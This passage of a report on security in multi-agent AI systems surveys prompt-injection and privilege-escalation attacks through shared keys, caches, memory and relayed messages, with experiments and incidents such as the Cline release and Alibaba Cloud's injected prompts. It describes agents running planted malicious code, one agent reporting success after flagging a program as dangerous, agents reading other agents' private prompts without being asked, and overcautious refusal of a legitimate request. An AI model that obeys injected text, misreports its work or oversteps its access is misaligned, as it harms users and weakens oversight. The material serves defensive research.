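A normal-looking reply is poor evidence that nothing went wrong, so detection has to rely on records of what the agent did. Most agent interfaces offer a history of tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. The harmful actions in their competition were also related to the user's task, so they would not stand out. Reading the model's reasoning has similar problems, and providers typically don't show users the raw version. David C recommends logging the model's full input and output along with its tool calls, and investigating failed calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to refine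 an attack.

Even a complete log of tool calls may not be enough when an attack changed only an argument. The log will show a payment to an account but not where the account number came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, argue for records that connect each action to the documents, tool results and memories that influenced it. If the text was stored in an earlier session, the records would have to link the action to that session and to a source that may no longer exist. None of the benchmarks they survey tests the whole chain, and few of the systems have any reported protection against tampering with the records.

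## What does a shared execution environment add to the risk?

An attacker who wants to trigger a particular tool call normally has to get text to an agent that has the tool. If several agents share an execution environment, getting text to any one of them may be enough, because that agent may be able to change the files, credentials, memory or messages that the others rely on. The added risk depends on what the agents share.

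### User accounts and processes

Agents that one person installs on a computer usually run under that person's account, as in the earlier example of two coding assistants. The operating system then gives a compromised agent the same rights as the others, so it can generally open their files and stop their processes. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues note in *Agents of Chaos* that OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, can by default access every file, credential and service on the personal machine where it runs.

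Agent software often lacks an internal boundary too. An operating system's kernel enforces file permissions at a higher privilege level than the programs it controls, so a misbehaving program cannot simply switch the check off. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw and three similar agents all control file access at the same privilege level at which they process input. Anything that takes over the input processing may therefore be able to interfere with the file access check.

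### Files and settings

A shared folder lets one agent test the code that another writes, but it can also expose material that the designers meant for only one agent. In *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), teams of coding agents could open files outside their working directories. Agents opened another agent's private prompt in 129 runs and the shared message log in 52, and in 16 runs they found a finished solution from a different run. No prompt asked for this or forbade it, and the agents openly reported what they found. The counts exclude anything agents read through the command line, so the true figures may be higher.

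Those runs involved no attacker, and the agents were only reading. A compromised agent that can also write to the folder could change the data another agent analyses, the code it runs or the project instructions it uses. *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation* (Willison, 2025) describes security researcher Johann Rehberger's finding that one coding agent could change settings that another follows.

Agents may also share files without their operators knowing. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) looked for ways that information could cross between agents in 14 deployments where they worked in parallel on separate tasks and conversations. Possible links included a common network, a writable service and a workspace that remained after the session ended. In one scoring system, two attempts at the same task had different names but used the same workspace, and a test confirmed that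 one attempt could overwrite the other's results.

### Credentials and build caches

Operators often give several agents the same key or service account because separate ones take work to set up and maintain. The service receiving the key then can't apply different limits to different agents, so every agent gets the permissions of the one that needs the most. A shared key is also easier to steal. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in four other countries, lists sharing keys across agents among the practices that let attackers steal them and impersonate a trusted agent.

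A build cache stores downloaded packages and the results of earlier builds so that automated jobs can reuse them. Projects share caches between jobs to save time and money, but sharing can remove the boundary between a job that handles text from strangers and a job that holds the keys for publishing software. If the publishing job reuses something the other job stored, a compromised agent in that other job could affect the published software without having the keys. A shared cache was involved in the 2026 incident at Cline, which makes a coding agent.

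Build systems can also extend an agent's powers without a cache. Goel describes a sandboxed agent that can start automated build and deployment jobs. The agent has few privileges of its own, but the jobs run with production credentials and permission to deploy. In a small test with GPT-5.1, an agent whose pipeline scripts could leak secrets behaved unsafely in all ten runs that had no defences.

### Memory and conversation history

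Shared memory saves agents from relearning the same things, but it can also remove the boundary between users. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a common knowledge base to help with later work. When a colleague asks what the group has been doing, the agent may answer from the same notes and reveal the scientist's unpublished research.

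Instructions, as well as secrets, can cross that boundary. The stored injections described earlier affected later sessions of the same agent, but when agents share a memory, an injection may affect a different agent used by a different person. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, cites research in which harmful content spread more readily among agents with a shared memory than among agents with separate ones. It concludes that checking each agent separately is not enough, since the shared memory can carry the corrupted content.

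A shared conversation history can spread injected instructions more directly. Some systems add every message to every agent's prompt, so that developers don't have to decide in advance which agents need which information. If one agent then quotes a web page, the page's text reaches agents that have no browsing tool. Denying web access to the agent that makes payments would therefore do little to protect it from instructions hidden in a web page.

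### Messages between agents

Agents that divide up a task have to exchange requests and results, even if they share nothing else. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, conducted in February 2026, each agent had its own virtual machine but shared chat channels with other agents, and unsafe practices still spread from one to another. The researchers had given the agents unusually broad powers and had not followed OpenClaw's security recommendations. They documented individual cases and did not estimate how often such things happen.

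Messages between agents can remove the boundary between agents that deal with outsiders and agents that hold powerful tools. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulated home. A user had installed a search agent from an outside supplier, and it had no tool for operating the door. When the user asked for a web search, the search agent sent the other agents a request to unlock the front door, and the agent that controlled the lock did so. The supplier had hidden the instruction in the search agent's setup, but the researchers found that text in a retrieved web page could trigger the same sequence. This is another case of the confused deputy, in which the lock agent is the deputy and the search agent is the customer.

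Ji and colleagues count the search agent's message as a violation in its own right. They start with the smallest set of actions that would fulfil a user's request *q*, and call this set $T_q$. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action $\tau_a$ outside the set:

$$\tau_a \notin T_q$$

The actions include messages to other agents as well as tool calls. Searching the web doesn't require unlocking a door, so the search agent has already overstepped when it asks the lock agent to unlock one, whether or not the lock agent complies. Under the definition in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, a violation would occur only when the lock tool ran. Counting messages lets a defender intervene earlier, but it requires knowing $T_q$, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge is often impossible in advance.

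### Why a tool list understates an agent's power

The search agent would have looked harmless to anyone who reviewed only its list of tools. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) argues that an agent's reach consists of everything its tools can do directly, everything those effects make possible, and so on. The paper tests this on one agent by sorting the effects of its tools into ten classes, such as writing files and using the network. A list taken at the start of the session missed 100 tools, 70% of the total, but none of the effects. One tool on that list, a shell that runs commands, covered five of the ten classes by itself. Each of those five effects remained available through the shell even when every other tool that had it was removed. The agent classified the tools itself from their descriptions, so the counts are approximate.

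The same reasoning applies to what an agent can do through its colleagues. Imagine a software project with two agents:

- Agent A sorts bug reports from the public. It has one tool that reads reports and another that sends requests to the project's hosting service. Its key for that service only permits it to attach notes to reports.
- Agent B maintains the software. It has three tools, which change the code, run a build and publish a release. They all work through the same hosting service, with a more powerful key.

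Suppose a bug report contains an injection and agent A follows it. If the agents are isolated, so that they have separate keys and B never sees A's notes, the attacker can misuse only A's two tools. The result might be some misleading notes.

If both agents use B's key, the attacker can also have A send requests to change the code, run a build or publish a release. The service accepts them because the key is valid. This gives A direct use of all three of B's powers without changing A's tool list or involving B's model. It depends on A's second tool being able to send any kind of request. If the tool could only attach notes, and A had no other way to use the key, sharing the key would not add to the risk.

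In a third arrangement, the agents have separate keys, but B reads A's notes before deciding what to fix. Agent A still cannot publish anything itself, but it can write a note that might lead B to do so. The attack works only if B reads the note, B's model proposes the call the attacker wants, and B's harness runs that call.

| Arrangement | A's own tools | B's powers that A can use directly | B's tools that A may influence |
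|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared key | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Separate keys, B reads A's notes | 2 | 0 | 3 |

An attacker could misuse up to five tools in both of the connected arrangements, but is more likely to succeed when the agents share a key. Let *p* be the probability that the injection takes over A, and *q* the probability that a note from the compromised A then leads B to make the harmful call. The attacker's probability of success is about *p* with a shared key and $p \times q$ with separate keys. For example, if *p* were 10% and *q* were 30% (both invented figures), the attacker would succeed about 10% of the time with a shared key and 3% of the time with separate keys.

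Influencing B is therefore weaker than using B's keys directly, but a compromised A may be able to try more than once. If each of five notes had an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 83% ($1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$). This is only a rough guide, because real attempts on the same model would not be independent. Separate keys also help less if B runs what A writes instead of just reading it. If A can edit a script that B runs as part of every build, the edit takes effect without B's model having to follow an injected instruction.

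The coding scenario in *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of how ideas spread among agents, resembles the third arrangement. The agent that starts out compromised can only send messages, while its teammates can run commands and edit files.

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes a strict rule for such cases. When agents call one another in a chain $\pi$, the chain may use only the tools that every agent in it holds:

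$$T(\pi) = \bigcap_{\ell=0}^{k} T_{v_\ell}$$

Here $T_{v_\ell}$ is the set of tools that agent $v_\ell$ may use, and $\bigcap$ means the tools common to all the sets. Agents A and B have no tools in common, so no request that passes from A to B could lead to a build or a release. The rule would stop the attack, but it would also stop A from legitimately asking B to fix a bug, and developers divide work among specialist agents because their tools differ. The rule also works only if the system recognises the chain. A note that A leaves in a file on Monday and B opens on Thursday may not look like a call from one agent to another.

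Surapani and colleagues describe a less restrictive principle, under which authority should narrow each time one agent delegates to another. If one agent asks another to summarise a document, for instance, the second should not inherit permission to edit it. Without such limits, they warn, the final action can carry valid credentials but no longer be connected to what the user authorised.

### How a relayed message gains trust

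When agent A reads a stranger's bug report, the harness marks the text as a tool result, and A's developer may have trained or instructed the model to be wary of such text. If A then passes on a request from the report in its own words, agent B receives it as a message from A, and the stranger's name, the original wording and the tool-result label may all be missing. B's standing instructions may even tell it to do what A asks, because the two are meant to work together.

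An agent that refuses to lie can still pass on false information. *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026) tested agents that represented a professor and teaching assistants arranging a schedule. The agents refused when their users told them directly to deceive the others, but they relayed false information when a malicious user presented it as fact. Whether an agent should believe such a message depends on who has authority over the subject, which the message may not reveal. For example, the instructor's agent has the authority to announce a new deadline, but a student's agent does not.

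Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models would follow a request from another agent that they had refused in other circumstances. In one setup, a single agent that could run commands read a document with a hidden instruction to run malicious software. In another, the agent that read the document could not run commands and had to ask a second agent that could. Of 18 models available in mid-2025, 15 ran the software in the single-agent setup, and all 18 ran it when the request came from another agent. The three that ran it only when another agent asked were Gemini 2.5 Pro and two Llama models.

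The researchers counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the software even once in up to 18 attempts, so "all 18" does not mean that the attack always worked. They attribute the difference to models' trust in other agents, but the second agent also had less information, because it received the command without the surrounding document, and its only job was to carry out the other agent's instructions. Under both explanations, the design is weak because the agent that saw the suspicious text was not the one that had to decide whether to act.

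An orchestrator may also decide which agents to trust by the names they display. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight orchestrator models four subagents, one of which had a risky goal. The orchestrator could see labels stating whether each subagent's model came from the same developer as its own. Orchestrators obtained the risky subagent's response in 25.9% of tasks when the labels were accurate and in 74.6% when they were reversed. In the paper's paired examples, the models behind the labels also changed, so the labels may not account for the whole increase.

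When another subagent contradicted the risky response, the orchestrator still acted on it in an average of 72.0% of cases across 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness. In tests with one orchestrator, harm was slightly to clearly higher in all three harnesses when identity labels were verified as genuine. The researchers suggest that verification made the risky subagent more credible. A compromised agent still has its own name and valid key, so verifying its identity cannot show that its advice is sound.

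### Why shared identities make it harder to find the source

After an incident, investigators need to know which agent acted so that they can stop it, work out what else it did and find the text that misled it. If several agents share one key, the service's log shows that the key was used but not which agent used it. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) points out that a compromised agent extracting data then looks the same as a legitimate agent doing its work. The investigators may have to revoke the key, which also stops the agents that weren't compromised.

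Shared files cause a similar loss. The same paper describes 20 agents that record their progress in one file, which holds a single timestamp for the latest completed job. Each update replaces the one before, so the file cannot show which agent handled which records. A hospital would have to reprocess the data from the original systems to find out which patient records arrived on a particular day.

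An attack may leave nothing suspicious in the log. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's identity, so the records look legitimate.

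The guidance recommends that each agent have its own identity and keys. This would show which agent used a credential, but not why. In the two-agent example, if B published a release because of A's note, the log would correctly list it under B's name. Investigators who looked only at B might restart it or replace its model, leaving A able to write another note. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) treats tracing a poisoned message or memory back through several agents to its origin as an open research question.

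### Which kinds of sharing are easy to give up

Separating agents has an obvious drawback, because sharing is often what makes a group of them useful. Agents that cannot see one another's results may repeat work, contradict each other or miss a problem that another agent has already found. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* notes that shared memories and knowledge stores improve coordination but also give malicious content a lasting way to spread.

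Much of the sharing between agents exists only because nobody prevented it. In the research for *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026), some agents tried to read the solutions of others working in parallel. File permissions blocked those attempts, but all the agents could use the same temporary folder. The researchers first discarded the 11% of runs in which information might have crossed between agents, although in most of these the agents had used the folder innocently. They then reran the agents in separate containers that exposed only the code they needed. Neither step changed the study's conclusions.

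Version history is another accidental channel. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), a coding agent used a project's shared history to read another agent's unfinished solution, and other agents twice saved notes for whoever worked on the project next. The researchers gave each run a fresh copy of the project, with no history and no trace of the other runs, rather than rely on telling the agents to stop.

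The agents in these studies were meant to work independently, so separating them had no drawback. Agents that work as a team need to share some results, but they can still have separate workspaces. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) gives each agent its own working copy of the code and keeps one shared document, which records what has helped and what has caused crashes so that agents don't repeat failures. *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), a system for mathematical research, gives each subagent its own folder and uses file permissions to stop the others from changing its contents. This also means each version of a file can be traced to the agent that wrote it.

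Temporary folders, working copies and unneeded version history are easy to separate. Separate keys take more administration, but they don't stop agents from exchanging results. Keeping the caches of trusted and untrusted jobs apart makes some builds slower. Messages and shared notes are much harder to give up, because agents use them to collaborate, and removing one channel may only move the traffic to another. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and then disabled their memory tool. Some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

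## What have experiments and incidents shown?

A single demonstration proves an attack is possible, but not that it would often succeed. Repeated trials can measure a success rate, though only for the models and scenarios tested. Evidence of real harm has to come from incidents outside the laboratory, where investigators often can't establish exactly what happened.

### One supplier's description and another supplier's tool

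In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that one supplier's tool could change how an agent used another supplier's tool, even if the agent never called the first one. The company's *MCP Security Notification* (2025) describes a test with Cursor, a coding agent, connected to two MCP servers. One was trustworthy and offered a tool for sending email. The other offered a tool that supposedly added numbers, but its description also contained false instructions for using the email tool.

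The model's prompt contained both tool descriptions. When the user asked for an email to a particular person, Cursor called the trusted email tool but put the attacker's address in the recipient field. A history of tool calls would have listed only the trusted tool, and the change appeared only in the call's arguments.

Asking the user for approval might not have helped. In another of the company's tests, a malicious tool got Cursor to read private login keys and pass them to the tool as an argument. Cursor asked for confirmation, but its dialog hid most of the argument, including the keys. A supplier could also change a tool's description after the user had approved it.

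*Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) describes an attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated on an agent connected to WhatsApp. A server controlled by the attacker first offered a harmless tool and later replaced its description. The new description led the agent to send the user's message history to the attacker through the genuine WhatsApp tool. Willison noted that the WhatsApp tool might be unsafe even without the malicious server, because a stranger could send the user a message containing similar instructions. He does not think the weakness is specific to MCP.

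These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but Invariant Labs, which develops security products for agents, reported no success rates or victims. Each test involved a single agent, so the suppliers shared a prompt but not a machine or files.

### A web page that got teams of agents to run code

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how often an attack on a team of agents succeeded. The Cornell Tech researchers tested AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building such teams, with as few changes to the default settings as possible.

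The researchers tried three of AutoGen's methods for deciding which agent acts next. Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order. Selector has an orchestrator that chooses the next agent at each step. Magentic-One's orchestrator also keeps a written record of the task and its progress. The AutoGen teams included separate agents for reading files, browsing the web, writing code and running it. The researchers used the default orchestrator for Crew AI and a system called Data Interpreter for MetaGPT.

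In the main experiment, a user asked the team of agents to look at a web page that an attacker controlled. The page led the team to download a file containing a malicious program and text that imitated an error report. The text presented running the program as the way to proceed. The agent that read this text passed it on as a report on its own work. The rest of the team then treated the supposed error as an obstacle to the user's request, and an agent that could run code ran the program. Triedman and colleagues describe the agent that read the text as a confused deputy that launders the attacker's request by presenting it as a trusted agent's report.

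The program would have given the attacker remote control of the machine. To measure success safely, the researchers changed the agent that runs code to record a marker instead of running the program. They tested two wordings of the user's request with three versions of the false error and ran each combination ten times, which gave 60 runs for each pairing of system and model. The table shows the share of runs in which the attack succeeded.

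| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 58% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 64% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 58% |
| Crew AI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 45% |

The paper summarises these results as average success rates across models, which range from 45% to 64%. Four of the five published averages are lower than the plain mean of the figures in their row, and the plain means range from about 49% to 77%. Success rates also differed widely between models. On MetaGPT, for example, the attack succeeded in 90% of runs with GPT-4o and 2% with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

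Success also depended on how the attacker delivered the text. When a single page held both the false error and the malicious program, the average success rate for the AutoGen systems fell to between 19% and 22%. When the page showed its text only as a screenshot, the rate was between 27% and 36%. In a separate test on Crew AI, the attacker instructed the team of agents to collect and send back personal information about the user. This attack succeeded in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and on whether the text came from a web page or a local file.

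Triedman and colleagues call their method control-flow hijacking because it changes which agent acts next. They distinguish it from indirect prompt injection, although it is a form of indirect prompt injection by the usual definition. The distinction matters for interpreting the results because three injection templates from earlier research had success rates of only 0% or 1% on the same systems. A developer who had tested only those templates would have concluded that the systems were safe.

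The researchers compared the attack with harmless tasks, those older templates and direct requests from the user, but they ran every test on teams of agents. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a single agent would have run the program after reading the same page. Lupinacci and colleagues addressed that question more directly in the comparison described earlier.

### Why refusals did not protect the system

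OpenAI's models usually refused when the user openly asked for the malicious action. GPT-4o refused 72% of such requests and never carried one out, while GPT-4o mini refused 86% and carried out 6%. But GPT-4o systems executed the malicious program in 58% to 90% of runs under the web page attack. The Gemini models never refused the open request, so their results provide little evidence about whether refusals help.

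Some agents objected during the attacks. In one AutoGen run, the code-writing agent refused to write the malicious program. The file-reading agent then wrote a similar program, with a note that it was dangerous and should not be run, but the code-running agent ran it.

In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised that the program was malicious and put warnings in the code, but reported success to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then told the coding agent to run the program. In another run, the orchestrator itself noted the danger. It decided to read the file safely and practised on a dummy file, but ran the malicious program when it returned to the original file.

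A refusal in these systems was one message among many, and no rule in the software made it binding on the other agents. An orchestrator also has to find another way forward when one agent fails, or any single failure would stop the team. To the orchestrator, a refusal on safety grounds may look much like an ordinary failure. The paper presents these runs as individual cases, so they show that a team can override or lose a refusal but not how often that happens.

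In one experiment, a user asked a team of AutoGen agents to describe a harmless file, which happened to be in the same folder as some of the researchers' attack files. After finishing the task, the agents explored the folder without being asked to, opened one of the attack files and ran the malicious program inside. An attacker who can leave a file in a folder that agents share may therefore not need a user to direct the agents to it.

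### Tests with newer models

All four models in the Cornell Tech experiments date from 2024, so the 45% to 64% range does not show how current models would respond to the same page. Some later studies used the same models. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) tested AutoGen and Magentic-One with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. It found that one malicious email among those a system searched could lead the system to run code during a harmless task, such as writing a summary. In the tests, this allowed the theft of login keys.

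*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) tested six more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers ran each model in ten agents built for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The targets were decoys containing malicious programs for the agents to find. Some models refused to start the job. In every run where the model started, the agent found, downloaded, inspected and ran the program.

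That is a striking result for models of this age, but penetration testing is unusual because it routinely involves running unfamiliar programs found on someone else's machine. An assistant asked to summarise a web page has no reason to run anything. The refusals were objections to the penetration testing itself, so they don't show that any model recognised the trap.

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, November 2026) came closer to the Cornell Tech question of what happens when one agent relies on another's report. Wang and Mannby gave unmodified copies of Claude Code and Codex 180 questions each about fictional events, along with a store of files containing the answers. They left the genuine records in place but added forged ones that supported wrong answers. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference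 line that all the genuine records had.

In one condition, the orchestrator searched the files itself. In the other, it had to send a cheaper subagent to search them and rely on the subagent's report. In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the subagent was Claude Haiku 4.5, while Codex used two versions of GPT-5.6.

One forgery was a fake note from a senior archivist. When the orchestrators read the files themselves, it misled Claude Code on 1 of the 180 questions and Codex on none. When they delegated the reading to a subagent, it misled Claude Code on 20 questions and Codex on 44. Combining several forgeries raised Claude Code's errors from 1 to 75. Errors stayed at or near zero when the subagent was the same model as the orchestrator, which suggests that the failures came from having a weaker model read the files, not from delegation itself.

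The reports that Claude Code's subagent sent back help explain the 75 errors. When the orchestrator read the forged files itself, it always pointed out the missing reference line. The subagent mentioned the missing line in only 96 of 180 cases. The orchestrator gave the wrong answer in 22% of those cases, compared with 64% of the cases where the subagent didn't mention it. This pattern did not appear with the archivist's note, so omitted warnings can't be the whole explanation.

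The study's title overstates the case. With the combined forgeries, Haiku alone gave 136 wrong answers, compared with 75 from the whole system. Strong models were sometimes misled too. When Codex's orchestrator read the files itself, a forged correction notice misled it on 172 questions, so delegation could not have added many more errors. The attack did not carry over to a code repository, where the orchestrator could easily check the original.

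Wang and Mannby measured wrong answers rather than unauthorised tool calls, but false data can also lead to a harmful call. When the researchers planted an explicit instruction instead of a false record, the agents resisted it in every setting tested. This suggests that current agents may ignore a crude injection but still act on another agent's mistaken account of the facts.

Researchers continue to find weaknesses in current products. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes a July demonstration by Mozilla's 0DIN in which a clean-looking code repository exposed Claude Code to prompt injection and put credentials at risk. Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) reports that Manifold Security showed in the same month that another browser extension could trigger Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar.

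In the Chrome attack, an extension faked a user's click in the same browser as Claude for Chrome. Claude for Chrome runs certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, and it did not check that the click was real. If the user had turned on the mode that lets Claude act without asking, Claude read the content silently. This is a confused deputy attack that depends on sharing a browser, and it would have worked even if the model resisted every injected instruction. Both findings are demonstrations, not reports of attacks on users.

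### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline makes an open-source coding agent that developers had installed more than five million times by early 2026. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an automated job in which Claude read each new bug report on the project's public GitHub page and responded to it. Anyone with a GitHub account could put text into the agent's prompt by filing a report. The maintainers also allowed the agent to run commands and edit files, neither of which it needed to do to sort reports.

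They had taken one precaution, which was to give the job a GitHub key that could not change Cline's source code. But the job shared a build cache with another automated job, which published a test version of Cline every night and held keys that could also publish full releases. If an attacker used a bug report to get the agent to run their code, that code could leave altered files in the cache for the nightly job to run.

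Security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw in late December. In *Clinejection*, Khan (2026) says he reported it to Cline on 1 January through GitHub's private channel and by email. He followed up several times, including a message to the chief executive, but got no substantive reply. He published his findings on 9 February, and within half an hour Cline removed the bug-sorting job and began replacing its keys.

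Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) reports that the company then deleted the wrong key while replacing the one for npm, a public registry from which developers download software packages. It checked a management page that showed no active keys, but that page did not list the exposed key. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that they had working Cline keys. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied the next day that none of the old keys still worked.

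On 17 February someone used the surviving npm key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was identical to the previous release, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, the open-source personal assistant discussed earlier. The release stayed online for about eight hours before Cline replaced it and revoked the key. The incident did not affect Cline's extensions for code editors.

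*Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports about 4,000 downloads of the release. Some were probably automated, so the number of people affected is uncertain. Microsoft's security team saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (Briefly, 2026), which is independent evidence that the release reached real machines.

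Cline says that the release delivered no malicious code and that nobody accessed user data, and Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* rates the overall impact as low. Likhith, whose company StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes after it appeared, is more worried because OpenClaw has broad access to the computer, keeps running in the background and stays installed after the user removes Cline. Installing such software without permission is harmful, but whoever held the same key could have done much more harm by sending every one of those machines a program that steals passwords.

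Khan's tests were separate from this attack. He ran them on a copy of Cline's repository, using his own account with the model's provider. The agent ran his code in every attempt, although he doesn't say how many he made. He tested only this step, and worked out the rest of the route, through the cache to the publishing keys, from the project's settings and his earlier research on build caches.

The person behind the February release may have taken the same route, but this is less certain. Khan noticed unusual failures in Cline's nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February that resembled the traces left by a cache-tampering tool he had published. He thought the bug-sorting agent was the most obvious way in but could not confirm it. Cline's account describes what an attacker could have done with the flaw and says that a third party used the exposed key, but it does not show how the third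 party got the key. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* (2026) states that the exact method of the theft has not been publicly confirmed.

The incident is therefore firm evidence that an unauthorised release took place and that an outsider could have hijacked the agent, but only circumstantial evidence that prompt injection of the agent led to the release. The nightly job had no language model that could have refused to run altered files.

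### Injected text on the public web

Companies that scan the web for planted instructions have found many, mostly crude. In April 2026 Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion web pages a month. Google searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had its Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection.

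Many of the actual injections were pranks, such as instructions for AI assistants to change their tone. Other site owners wanted assistants to promote their business, add context to a summary or stay away from the site. A few pages contained instructions for agents to send out private data, and several contained instructions to delete the user's files. Google thought these looked mostly like experiments by individuals and that the deletion attempts were unlikely to work.

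The number of malicious injections Google found rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could represent a few pages or many. Its search also missed most social media and may have missed injections that avoided the usual phrases. Those injections may be more dangerous, because OpenAI found that the most effective attacks resemble ordinary messages.

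The security company Forcepoint ran a similar search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling and not just isolated experiments.

Reports from later in the year point to financial motives. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found sites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. The hidden text is evidence that someone tried, or prepared to try, to make agents pay, but investigators would need records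 from the agent or the payment service to establish that an agent did.

The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes a December 2026 case involving a large technology company rather than criminals. A developer's AI agent was using Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool. After about an hour of normal use, some routine queries returned instructions to the agent instead of the usual answers. The instructions were to provide information that the queries didn't require: the user's login name and email address, the location of the project's code, and the agent's model, task, instructions and permitted tools.

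The developer repeated the requests with a separate program and found that the responses came over a connection with a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's service. That made it unlikely that someone had tampered with his copy of the tool, although another user of the same forum could not reproduce the behaviour. Alibaba Cloud then confirmed that it had sent the instructions. It said that his frequent requests had triggered a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse, and that it would stop returning such countermeasures as prompts.

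Few sources of tool results are more trustworthy to an agent than its own cloud provider, and a check on the sender's identity would have approved this response. The provider's authority over its own service allowed it to block the requests, but did not entitle it to details of the user's computer or the agent's instructions. The case establishes that a major supplier used indirect prompt injection against its customers' agents, but not that any data was disclosed. The developer supplied none of the information, there is no sign that any other agent did, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received any.

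## How often do injected instructions succeed, and do training and screening help?

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the company's account of how it tested that model before release, gives two success rates for prompt injections against an older model, Claude Opus 5. In a test that used a fixed collection of known attacks, a single attempt succeeded 0.4% of the time. In a test that used an attacking program that had practised on the test scenarios, 90.93% of attempts succeeded. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the attacker prepared and which defences were running.

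### Training, marking and probes

Developers train models to rank instructions by source. In a practice conversation, for instance, the user asks for a summary of a document that contains an instruction to email it to someone. The training rewards the model for writing the summary and penalises it for sending the email. OpenAI researchers published an early version of this method in 2024. The training makes the model give more weight to the labels in the prompt, but the model learns the ranking from examples, so an attack unlike those examples may still work.

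Developers therefore need a steady supply of new attacks to train against. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that the company trained through self-play, a method in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses it to find weaknesses and fix them before a wide release. The company says it built the model because its existing ways of finding attacks could not keep up and its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests.

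Training can also make a model too cautious. In an earlier example, an agent that had learned to resist injections also refused a legitimate instruction to fetch a code from the user's inbox.

Marking is an older method that costs less and that any developer can use, because it doesn't require retraining the model. The harness puts untrusted text between special markers, or alters the text throughout, for example by inserting an unusual character between words. The developer then instructs the model not to obey anything in text marked this way. An attacker can imitate markers at the start and end of a passage, but has more difficulty getting around a change made throughout the text. The model may still ignore marks, as it may ignore labels, because both are only part of its input.

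In many of its products, Anthropic also screens tool results with what it calls prompt injection probes. These are part of the product, unlike the probes mentioned earlier, which researchers used to study a model's internal state. A prompt injection probe inspects each tool result before the model acts on it and flags content that looks like an injected instruction. It can catch an attack that the model would have followed, but it can also flag harmless text, and attack success rates don't measure how often that happens. OpenAI, as reported earlier, thinks filters usually miss fully developed attacks. Anthropic has tested its models with and without probes, which gives some idea of how much they help.

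### The Gray Swan competition

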